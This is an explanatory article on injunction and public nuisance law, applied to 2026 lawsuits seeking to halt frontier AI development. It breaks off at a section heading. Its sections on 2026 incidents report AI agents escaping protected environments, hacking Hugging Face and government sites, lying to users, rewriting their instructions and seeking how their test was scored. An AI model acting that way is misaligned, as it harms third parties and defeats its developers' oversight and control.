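# Stopping AI before harm in court: preliminary injunctions and public nuisance claims

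## How injunctions and public nuisance claims work

An injunction is a court order that forbids or requires particular conduct. Courts in the United States mostly respond to wrongdoing by awarding money afterward. The injunction is the main exception because it lets a judge stop conduct while it is going on and sometimes before it begins. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public holds in common, such as public health or safety, and governments have long sought injunctions against public nuisances. In 2026 plaintiffs used both injunction requests and public nuisance claims against the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of the day. In September Florida's attorney general asked a state court to restrict OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 12 November four nonprofit groups asked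 a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI and four other companies from developing or deploying new models (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The law behind those requests is much older than AI and is easier to learn from an ordinary dispute. Suppose a company plans to build a chemical plant beside a town and store toxic gas there, and the residents fear a leak. Standing determines whether the residents may sue, or whether only the town or the state may. However frightening the gas is, the judge also needs some law that the plant breaks or would break, which could be public nuisance law or a statute such as a zoning ordinance. The test for a preliminary injunction determines whether the judge may act on early evidence, before a trial. Abatement is the remedy, a court order to remove the danger.

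### From complaint to judgment

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts and the legal claims. The defendant can immediately ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the alleged facts would not break any law even if they were true. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses under oath, in a stage called discovery. Trial, judgment and appeal follow. All this can take years, and the plant would be running by the time the case ended.

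A temporary restraining order can come within days of the complaint, occasionally before the defendant can respond. If a federal judge issues one without notice to the defendant, it expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction, which Florida's state courts call a temporary injunction, normally follows a hearing with both sides present and lasts until the case ends. A court grants a permanent injunction only after the plaintiff wins. A private plaintiff who obtains a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction must normally post a bond, so that the defendant can recover some of its losses if the order proves mistaken.

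Judges decide requests for early orders on limited evidence. In *McCoy v. Clem* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, two people who described themselves as representatives of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's estate asked for an order against a documentary with excerpts from a sex tape. Two days later, the day before a scheduled screening, the judge issued a restraining order against publishing any part of the tape, without having heard from the other side. After the other side responded, he learned that the plaintiffs had lacked authority to act for the estate when they filed, and that the excerpts totaled 38 seconds of a two-and-a-half-hour film. At a hearing about two weeks after the request, he dissolved the restraining order and refused a preliminary injunction. He stressed in his written reasons that the refusal was also provisional because the record was still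 very limited.

A preliminary injunction can last for years. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site, the county won a preliminary injunction in August 1981 after hearings on nine separate days. The Supreme Court of California upheld it in November 1983, and the case had still not gone to trial.

### The federal test

Federal judges take their test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). A plaintiff must establish four things:

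1. It is likely to win the case. Lawyers call this likelihood of success.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case ends if the judge does nothing. Harm is irreparable when money paid after trial could not make it good.
3. The balance of equities favours it, which in practice means that the harm it would suffer without the order outweighs the harm the defendant would suffer under it.
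4. An injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups sued the Navy over sonar training off southern California that they believed injured whales and dolphins, arguing that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement. A trial judge imposed six restrictions, and the Navy challenged two of them, including a duty to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the West, upheld the restrictions and held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too lenient and held that irreparable harm must be likely.

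The Navy won on the other half of the test, however. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that even if the harm to the animals was irreparable, the need for anti-submarine training plainly outweighed it. He accepted senior officers' predictions that the restrictions would damage training, though the Ninth Circuit had dismissed those predictions as speculative. The Court did not decide whether the plaintiffs were likely to win. It added that a similar permanent injunction would also be wrong, because the claim was about a missing study, and a judge could order the study without stopping the sonar.

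The Court found it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, and that this was not a new type of activity with completely unknown effects. A first-of-its-kind chemical plant would be such an activity, so the remark may help people trying to stop one. But it is weak support for a general rule that novelty counts as harm, because the Court was discussing a statute whose purpose is to make agencies find out about unknown effects. The townspeople would also still struggle to show that harm is "likely." If engineers put the chance of a deadly leak at one in a thousand per year, a leak before trial is unlikely, no matter how much harm it would do to the town.

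The Ninth Circuit has kept a softer version of the first requirement. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), an environmental group sought to stop the logging of burned forest in Montana. The court held that a plaintiff who raises "serious questions going to the merits" can obtain an injunction without showing that it will probably win, if the balance of hardships tips sharply its way. Irreparable harm must still be likely, and the order must still serve the public interest. Other appeals courts had divided on whether such a sliding scale survived *Winter*, with the Second and Seventh Circuits keeping theirs and the Fourth abandoning its own. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit wrote that the more net harm an injunction can prevent, the weaker the plaintiff's legal claim can be.

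So the softer test helps residents who have a novel legal theory and solid evidence that gas will escape, but not those whose evidence of a leak is speculative, even if their legal theory is sound. The test also isn't easy to pass. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit stated both versions in *Native Ecosystems Council v. Webber*, an unpublished ruling on another Montana logging project, and refused the injunction because the plaintiffs had not raised even serious questions.

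### California and Florida

The 2026 suits against AI developers that ask for a halt are in state courts, which apply their own tests. In California, the judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and whether the plaintiff would suffer more in the meantime without the order than the defendant would under it. In *IT Corp.* the Supreme Court of California declined to fix the weight of either part. A judge may grant an injunction to a plaintiff who is fairly sure to win even though the balance of harms favours the defendant, and may refuse one to a plaintiff who will probably win if the order would do far more damage than it prevents. The court wrote that the aim is to minimise the harm that a mistaken interim decision may cause.

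Suppose the judge gives the residents a 40 percent chance of winning. Wrongly letting the plant start up would do 100 units of harm, and wrongly delaying it would do the company 20 units of harm. Refusing the order then has an expected harm of 40 (0.4 × 100) and granting it an expected harm of 12 (0.6 × 20), so the judge should grant the order even though the residents will probably lose. Judges do not write opinions this way, but the calculation shows why a plaintiff who alleges enormous harm would rather be in a California court than a federal one. It also shows why defendants worry that almost any legal claim would be enough if the alleged harm were large enough. California courts do require some possibility of success on the merits, but that is a low bar, so much depends on whether the judge believes the plaintiff's estimate of the harm.

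The harm need not be physical. Under the California Code, a court may grant an injunction when money would be inadequate, or when it would be extremely difficult to work out how much would be adequate. In a 2023 case about a water pipeline, a trial judge thought the plaintiff would probably prove that a public utility had skipped its environmental review, but he refused to halt the pipeline because he saw nothing in the record about harm to the public. According to Perkins Coie's *Preliminary Injunctions in CEQA Cases Require an Evaluation of Harm*, the appeals court found the violation a "near certainty", set the refusal aside and told the judge to reconsider, taking into account the public's interest in informed decisions. If the chemical company had skipped its own review, the town could make the same argument before any gas arrived.

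Florida's ordinary test looks more like the federal one. *Storer Communications, Inc. v. State, Dept. of Legal Affairs*, a 1991 Florida decision, lists irreparable harm, a clear legal right to the order, the lack of an adequate remedy in money, and the public interest. Florida judges generally take "clear legal right" to mean a substantial likelihood of success.

### When a government is the plaintiff

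A government that sues under a statute often has less to prove, especially on irreparable harm. In *Storer*, the state sued over a misleading notice to consumers. The court held that the state did not have to establish irreparable harm because Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act authorises it to seek injunctions. Later Florida decisions have also dropped the requirements to show that money would be an inadequate remedy and that an injunction would serve the public interest, so the state need only show a substantial likelihood of success. The Act covers people who are likely to violate it, so the state can sue before a violation. If the chemical company were about to advertise its tanks as leak-proof, knowing that they were not, Florida could seek an order against the advertisement without proving that anyone had been harmed.

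This shortcut applies to claims under the Act. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, moved for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, as Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. His complaint combines deceptive trade practices with negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. The injunction would stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe and from developing new models without outside safeguards. The shortcut fits the advertising request much better than the request about developing models. The motion was still pending in mid-November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

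California gives governments a presumption rather than an exemption. Imperial County had granted IT Corporation a permit for geothermal waste and pesticide containers, but the county's planning director found that about 66 percent of what the site took in over two months came from other industries. A county ordinance provided for injunctions against such violations. The court reasoned that when legislators ban an activity and authorise injunctions against it, they have already decided that it does significant public harm. So if a government shows a reasonable probability of success, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, the judge has to weigh the actual harms on both sides.

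IT Corporation could not make that showing. It stood to lose substantial revenue, but it could still handle the wastes its permit covered. It would have had a better argument against an order closing the whole site, as would any company ordered to stop its main business. The law firm Severson notes that the presumption also applies to orders that require action, although judges scrutinize an order more closely if it changes the existing state of affairs. A town could therefore invoke the presumption when seeking an order to make the plant install gas sensors.

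By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), a labour case, that a federal agency seeking a preliminary injunction under a statute must meet the ordinary four-part test unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise.

### What makes something a public nuisance

None of these tests creates a legal claim, so the plaintiff has to bring one. For a danger to a whole community, the traditional claim is public nuisance. The usual definition comes from section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law published in 1979 by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the Restatement, but it is not itself law. *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (Kendrick, 2023) quotes the core of the definition: "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". An interference may be unreasonable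 because it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, because a statute or regulation already forbids the conduct, or because the effect is lasting and the person responsible has reason to know of it. Schwartz (2006), who writes from the defence side, gives the classic examples of explosives stored inside a city and noxious odours in the public air.

*Litigating Public Nuisance Claims* (Mullenix, 2023) divides the modern claim into four elements: the defendant's affirmative conduct, an unreasonable interference caused by that conduct, a right common to the general public, and a condition that a court can abate. The chemical plant easily meets all four if it vents foul gas over the town. If it ruins only one neighbour's garden, the neighbour has a claim for private nuisance, which protects the use of land, but the town may have no claim. Judges often decide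 whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, as in the 2009 federal climate ruling quoted in USLegal's *Public Nuisance Law and Legal Definition*. The jobs and chemicals the plant provides would count in its favour.

California defines nuisance by statute. Under section 3479 of the Civil Code, a nuisance is anything that is injurious to health, offensive to the senses or obstructive to the free use of property, in a way that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Unlawfully blocking a public street, park or waterway also counts. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public when it affects an entire community or neighbourhood, or a considerable number of people, at the same time, even if some are affected more than others.

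A negligence plaintiff must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure injured the plaintiff. A product liability plaintiff must prove an injury caused by a defective product or a missing warning. Either claim normally ends in damages, which are money for harm already done. If a company's tanks leak and poison residents, the residents can sue the company for carelessness and perhaps the maker of a faulty valve as well, but they usually have no such claim before the leak. The contrast between damages and orders to stop a harm goes back to England. IADC's *History of Public Nuisance* explains that courts of law there awarded money, while separate courts of equity issued injunctions and ordered abatement. A nuisance claim can also succeed against a careful defendant, because a plant with the best filters on the market may still be intolerable next to a school.

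Lawyers have extended the doctrine well beyond smells and explosives. Kendrick counts more than three thousand public nuisance lawsuits over opioid painkillers, and lawyers also used the doctrine in the litigation that led tobacco companies to settle with the states for $246 billion.

### Abatement

Abating a nuisance means ending it. A court can order a company to stop venting gas from its plant, move its tanks or shut the plant down. If the harm will continue after the conduct stops, as with chemicals already in the groundwater, the court may make the company pay for the cleanup. This payment can look like damages, but its purpose is to remove a continuing danger, not to compensate people for past losses.

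Courts usually order abatement after finding that a nuisance exists, so a plaintiff who wants a plant stopped before trial must also meet the test for a preliminary injunction. A plaintiff who sues before construction must also persuade the judge that the nuisance will occur. Local law can make a nuisance easier to prove. Imperial County's code, for example, declared any land use that violated its zoning rules a public nuisance and directed the county's lawyers to sue for abatement, so proving the violation also proved the nuisance.

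### Standing

Standing is the plaintiff's legal right to bring the claim. In federal court, the plaintiff must have an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court order would relieve. State courts set their own rules. Towns and states seldom have trouble establishing standing for a public nuisance claim, because protecting common rights is their job. Since an English case of 1536, private people have needed an injury different in kind from everyone else's. A resident whose well the plant poisons has such an injury, but one who only shares the town's fear probably does not. The Second Restatement is more generous to private people who seek only an injunction or abatement, not damages. According to Baker McKenzie's *The US plaintiffs class action bar increasingly looks to and relies upon* (2020), they may sue if they have standing to represent the public. That rule leaves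 open when a person has such standing. California's Civil Code keeps the older rule of special injury. The nonprofits in the November 2026 suit allege that the companies' models injured them by forcing them to divert resources from other planned work.

### Borrowing a nuisance through the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, offers another route. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of almost any other law, even one that gives private people no right to sue. Lawyers call this borrowing. For example, if only state inspectors could enforce the rules on storing toxic gas, a shopkeeper who lost money when the plant broke those rules could still bring a UCL claim and ask for an order to obey them. A plaintiff can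 borrow public nuisance law in the same way. A court may also enjoin anyone who "proposes to engage" in a prohibited practice, so it could act before the plant opened.

The "unfair" branch can cover conduct that no specific law forbids. California courts disagree about its limits in consumer cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require the plaintiff to tie the unfairness to a policy that legislators have adopted. The November 2026 complaint draws on policies of that kind. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), it alleges that the companies violated California's policies of promoting safe development of frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access.

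Under the UCL, private plaintiffs can obtain an injunction and the return of money the defendant took from them, but not damages. Since a 2004 ballot measure, they must also have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice. Public prosecutors don't need to show such a loss, and they can also seek civil penalties. They can use the presumption from *IT Corp.*, while a nonprofit suing under the same statute must prove the interim harm.

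## The argument that courts should halt frontier AI development now

Between June and November 2026, three sets of plaintiffs asked American judges to stop AI companies from building more capable models, or to let them continue only under conditions. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked for a halt in September. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, and four nonprofit groups sued five developers in November. Their legal claims differ, but they share most of an argument:

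1. The people who run the frontier AI companies say that their technology could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction.
2. They also say that they do not fully understand their models and cannot reliably control them.
3. In 2026 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers when nobody had told them to.
4. The companies keep going, and no regulator has made them stop.
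5. Nobody can undo a catastrophe with a judgment after trial, so a court should issue an injunction now.

The plaintiffs argue that general laws against nuisances and against unfair or deceptive business practices already forbid what the companies are doing, even without action by Congress. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, said the nonprofits want the court to "apply existing law", according to their press release in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. They see a gap in enforcement. The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation for fear of weakening the country against China, Hindustan Times reported.

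The plaintiffs' best evidence comes from the defendants. Residents who feared a chemical plant would have to find engineers to testify that its tanks might leak, and the company would find others to testify that they would not. Plaintiffs suing AI developers can quote the companies' own leaders saying that their technology might cause mass deaths.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

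On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, in the state circuit court for Highlands County. He wants to hold Altman personally liable. By then, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, prosecutors had read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of shooting eight people, two of whom died, at Florida State University in April 2025. The complaint's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants an injunction, damages, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

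In June, before it asked for a halt to new models, Florida was mainly attacking ChatGPT as a consumer product. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Uthmeier contrasts OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's performance. OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of PhD experts in the user's pocket. Uthmeier cites a study by broadcasters that found errors in about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about world events. He also alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted minors, and he blames these harms on OpenAI's desire to win an AI "arms race". He asks the court to end the unlawful practices within Florida and to abate the nuisance.

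OpenAI first tried to remove the case to federal court, which a defendant can do when a federal court would have had jurisdiction from the start. Uthmeier had prepared for this by relying only on Florida law in the complaint and disclaiming any federal claim. In July his office called OpenAI's arguments for removal "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's' *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). Judge Aileen Cannon of the federal court for the Southern District of Florida agreed that OpenAI had clearly failed to meet the requirements and sent the case back to state court, as Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reported. There, Florida can use its lighter burden under the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

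On 28 September Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction. Reporters disagree about the length of his motion, which WLRN put at 39 pages and Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, at 49. They agree about the orders he wants. Until the case ends, OpenAI would have to stop:

- developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval
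- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
- collecting data from Florida children under 13 without notice and other safeguards
- misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, reliable and accurate, or failing to warn that it is not
- claiming human attributes for ChatGPT that it lacks
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged

The order on development is by far the broadest. It covers "any" model, so as worded it would apply to small research models as well as frontier ones. The orders about minors and children's data are limited to Florida, but the order on development is not, even though OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Tom's Hardware noted that the section of the Act behind the motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", which suggests that they would not apply outside Florida. The reported terms also do not name the third party or set the standard it would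 apply.

OpenAI can also argue that a case about how it sells ChatGPT in Florida cannot support an order about what it trains in California, because an interim order is supposed to protect the relief that the plaintiff could win at the end. Florida would answer that the race to build stronger models caused the harms it complained of in June. That answer rests on the nuisance and negligence claims, to which Florida's lighter burden does not apply.

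The motion remained pending on 12 November, when Hindustan Times cited court records.

### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 several states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, lists Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) counts eight states. The Fortune article also quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accusing OpenAI of lying to Iowans, so Iowa is evidently the eighth.

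The states rely on their consumer protection laws. Most of the conduct they describe resembles that in Florida's June complaint: dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia, and coaching in suicide and violence. But they also accuse OpenAI of releasing agents that hacked other companies, lied to users and rewrote their own instructions. Idaho told its court that the public now faced "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

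According to Hindustan Times, the states want financial penalties and an order that bars OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. "Aligned" means roughly that a model reliably pursues the aims its makers or users intend. Hindustan Times attributes the request to the states' suits as a group, and the wording may differ among the eight separate complaints, each brought under its own state's laws.

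This request is narrower than Florida's because it would leave OpenAI free to train models by ordinary methods. Its condition could be harder to satisfy, though, because the word "ensure" requires something close to a guarantee, while an outside reviewer can approve a model that seems safe enough. The nonprofits allege that every developer knows there is no reliable method of controlling these systems. If they are right, OpenAI could not meet the states' condition today, and the order would amount to a ban on self-improving models.

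An injunction deals with future conduct, which is a problem for the part of the case about teenagers. Fortune notes that all of the states' allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous. They have some support from Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, which said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

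### The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco

The suit of 12 November 2026 goes furthest. In San Francisco Superior Court, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities that develop AI under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) brings the claims under the UCL.

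Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two concern development: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that would match or far exceed people at most kinds of thinking. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control.

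The hacking claim has the strongest legal basis, because the nonprofits can rely on California's ban on unauthorised access to computers. They would still face an argument about whether a company "knowingly" accesses a computer when its agent does so unasked. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so the claim against building it depends much more on public nuisance and on the UCL's "unfair" branch. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computer systems. This allegation closely follows California's statutory definition of a nuisance, but the companies are likely to contest whether the definition fits an AI model and whether nonprofits may sue over it.

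News reports differ on how broad an order the groups want. Hindustan Times describes one barring further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes one barring companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into them. Under that version, the companies could still sell and repair their existing models, and human researchers could still study them. Tom's Guide likewise reported that nothing would change for users of existing chatbots. But the groups also object to deploying systems that hack or can escape control, and by their own account of events in 2026, models already in use might fit that description.

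It is also unclear when a halt would end. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants a freeze until the technology is under control and the American people have a say in its future. A judge could not easily tell when the second condition had been met. Florida's proposed order would let OpenAI resume once an independent reviewer approved.

The nonprofits don't get a lighter burden like Florida's, but California's ordinary test favors them because it lets greater harm make up for a weaker case. Suppose the judge gives them a 10 percent chance of winning. Let H be the harm of wrongly allowing development to continue, and D the harm of wrongly delaying it. Granting the order does less expected harm when 0.1 × H is greater than 0.9 × D, that is, when H is more than nine times D. If a delay would cost the companies $200 billion, the order would make sense where continued development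 exposed the public to more than $1.8 trillion in expected harm. The expected harm from a small chance of losing a large part of humanity easily exceeds that.

The weak point of this calculation is H, the expected harm, which is the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it would happen before the case ends and that the order would prevent it. The nonprofits have plenty of evidence that the companies' leaders fear a catastrophe at some point, but much less about the risk during the few years a lawsuit lasts.

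As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response. To obtain an order before trial, the nonprofits would need to file a separate motion, as Florida did, but coverage in the first two days described only the complaint.

### What the executives said

The nonprofits cite two remarks near the start of their complaint. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly."

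These statements are very effective publicity but weak evidence for an injunction. Altman's remark is eleven years old and gives a judge no information about current models. Amodei's estimate has no time limit, and "really, really badly" could include many outcomes that a halt at five companies would not prevent.

Florida's motion relies on more recent and more pointed statements, most of them from September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Uthmeier quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and he thought OpenAI was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. The motion also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for "broader interventions", and Altman, who told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could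 make "an extremely strong case" that they could be kept under human control.

Christiano's statement is probably the most useful to a plaintiff, because it addresses how near the harm is and whether the company is dealing with it. Altman's is useful because, if OpenAI's own chief executive thinks it should not train a model without a very strong safety case, an order requiring one would deprive the company of little that it claims to want. The main difference is that Florida would have an outsider judge the safety case, while Altman's standard leaves that to OpenAI.

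Both sets of plaintiffs also quote people who resigned. Florida cites Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, who wrote on leaving Anthropic in September that the companies were "gambling with our lives". The nonprofits cite David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, who said the risks were worse than the meltdown of a nuclear power station, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. Statements people make after leaving a company do not count as the company's own admissions, but former employees could testify about what they saw there, which might matter more than their estimates of the danger.

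Anthropic has reportedly made a more formal statement, warning in the filing for its planned sale of shares to the public that AI may pose existential risks to humanity. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in such filings, so they write them more carefully than they answer interview questions. But a judge would know that companies also list remote risks there to protect themselves from later suits.

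Uthmeier wrote, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer toward the Sirens. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request.

Altman's public position differed in one important respect. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, had voiced support for an industrywide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Florida and the eight states have sued only OpenAI, so any orders they won would hold back one company while its rivals continued. Altman could sincerely support an industrywide slowdown and still oppose those orders.

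The nonprofits' suit partly meets this objection because an order against all five developers would keep them level with one another, though not with developers outside the case. Companies may also be unable to arrange a slowdown among themselves without legal risk. Bot Mutiny noted that a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Obeying a court order would be less risky for the companies than making a private pact.

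### What AI agents did in 2026

The central incident happened in July. The nonprofits say hundreds of agents got out of protected environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They say OpenAI discovered this only days later.

OpenAI does not dispute the core of this account. It disclosed the breach and has since compared other cases to it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about how their test was scored, which makes them look less malicious. The episode is still good evidence for the claim that matters in court, that OpenAI's systems did serious things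 that OpenAI neither wanted nor noticed in time.

Other incidents on the plaintiffs' lists are smaller. The nonprofits describe an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Press reports tied both to OpenAI's agents. The nonprofits also cite a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled vote-count data from the state of Georgia, and their sources link both to Anthropic's models. Florida adds an attack on the software service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites. OpenAI again agrees that something happened involving the government websites, and the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company had disclosed it.

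The companies and the plaintiffs are further apart on the scale of the problem. The nonprofits write that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. Florida cites reports of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. By Tom's Hardware's count, OpenAI had published only six reports on misaligned behaviour in September, and those did not include the Australian case. In October, Fortune reported, OpenAI said that it was still reviewing such behaviour and had found nothing close to the July incident. These positions are compatible, because a count of cases under investigation does not show how many were serious. The company that holds the records has not let the plaintiffs count the cases themselves. Discovery would help to settle this, but it normally comes after a judge decides on an interim order.

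Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that, after Florida opened a criminal investigation in April, OpenAI said "ChatGPT is not responsible" for the shooting at Florida State University and described the chatbot as a general-purpose tool. On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reported that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss separate private suits over the shooting, arguing that established law did not recognise the claims.

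This leaves a gap in the evidence for a halt. The deaths that the states allege come from conversations with ChatGPT, and stopping work on new models would do little to prevent more of them. The incidents that bear most directly on new models have involved intrusions and false information, and the nonprofits' opening list of them includes no injury or death. The plaintiffs argue that stronger systems could cause a catastrophe because "existing, less powerful" ones have already got past their safeguards. That inference is reasonable, and several of OpenAI's leaders seem to share it, but it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

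### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

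The second pause was broader. On Friday 25 September OpenAI reported that it had paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. An agent in training had reached an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to contact. Florida filed its motion the following Monday, so the dates do not support some later accounts that put the pause after the motion and make it look like a response to the lawsuit. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The mid-November report in Hindustan Times repeats that September statement without saying whether training had restarted.

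The pauses help the plaintiffs because they suggest that OpenAI thought the danger serious enough to stop valuable work. They also show that a halt is physically possible and that the company can survive one, at least for a few weeks. The restart in August supports Uthmeier's demand for an outside reviewer, because OpenAI decided alone when it was safe to continue and had to stop again within a month.

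OpenAI can use the same facts in its defense. If it has already stopped training, a judge may doubt that irreparable harm is likely before trial and see no need for an emergency order. American courts are wary of defendants who stop voluntarily, because those defendants can start again once the case is over. A judge could address that risk by ordering OpenAI to give notice before it resumes training, which would interfere far less than a ban and give Florida time to return to court.

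### The companies' replies

Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' case, and the other companies did not immediately respond to journalists. By 13 November, none of the seven defendants had filed a formal answer, the document that admits or denies the allegations paragraph by paragraph. The companies' "admissions" are therefore public statements, which the plaintiffs can quote but which the companies will try to put in context.

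In response to Florida and the other states, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. On the halt, its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, cited the September pause and said that governments "have an important role to play in setting robust safety standards for AI". He added that OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies that covered the entire industry, "not just one company".

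Pusateri objected to one state setting the rules through a lawsuit against one developer. He did not claim that the models were safe enough to keep training, which would have been hard to argue while training was paused.

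## The arguments for restraint: leave it to legislatures, or act only on specific breaches

OpenAI's objection to one state setting rules for one developer is part of a wider argument that elected legislators, and the expert agencies they create, should make decisions about a whole technology because a judge in a single lawsuit is badly placed to do so. Some supporters of this argument want light regulation of AI, and others want strict regulation. A middle position accepts that a judge may act before harm occurs, but only to stop a defined breach of the law and only for a plaintiff with a concrete interest in stopping it.

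### Why a judge may be the wrong person to decide

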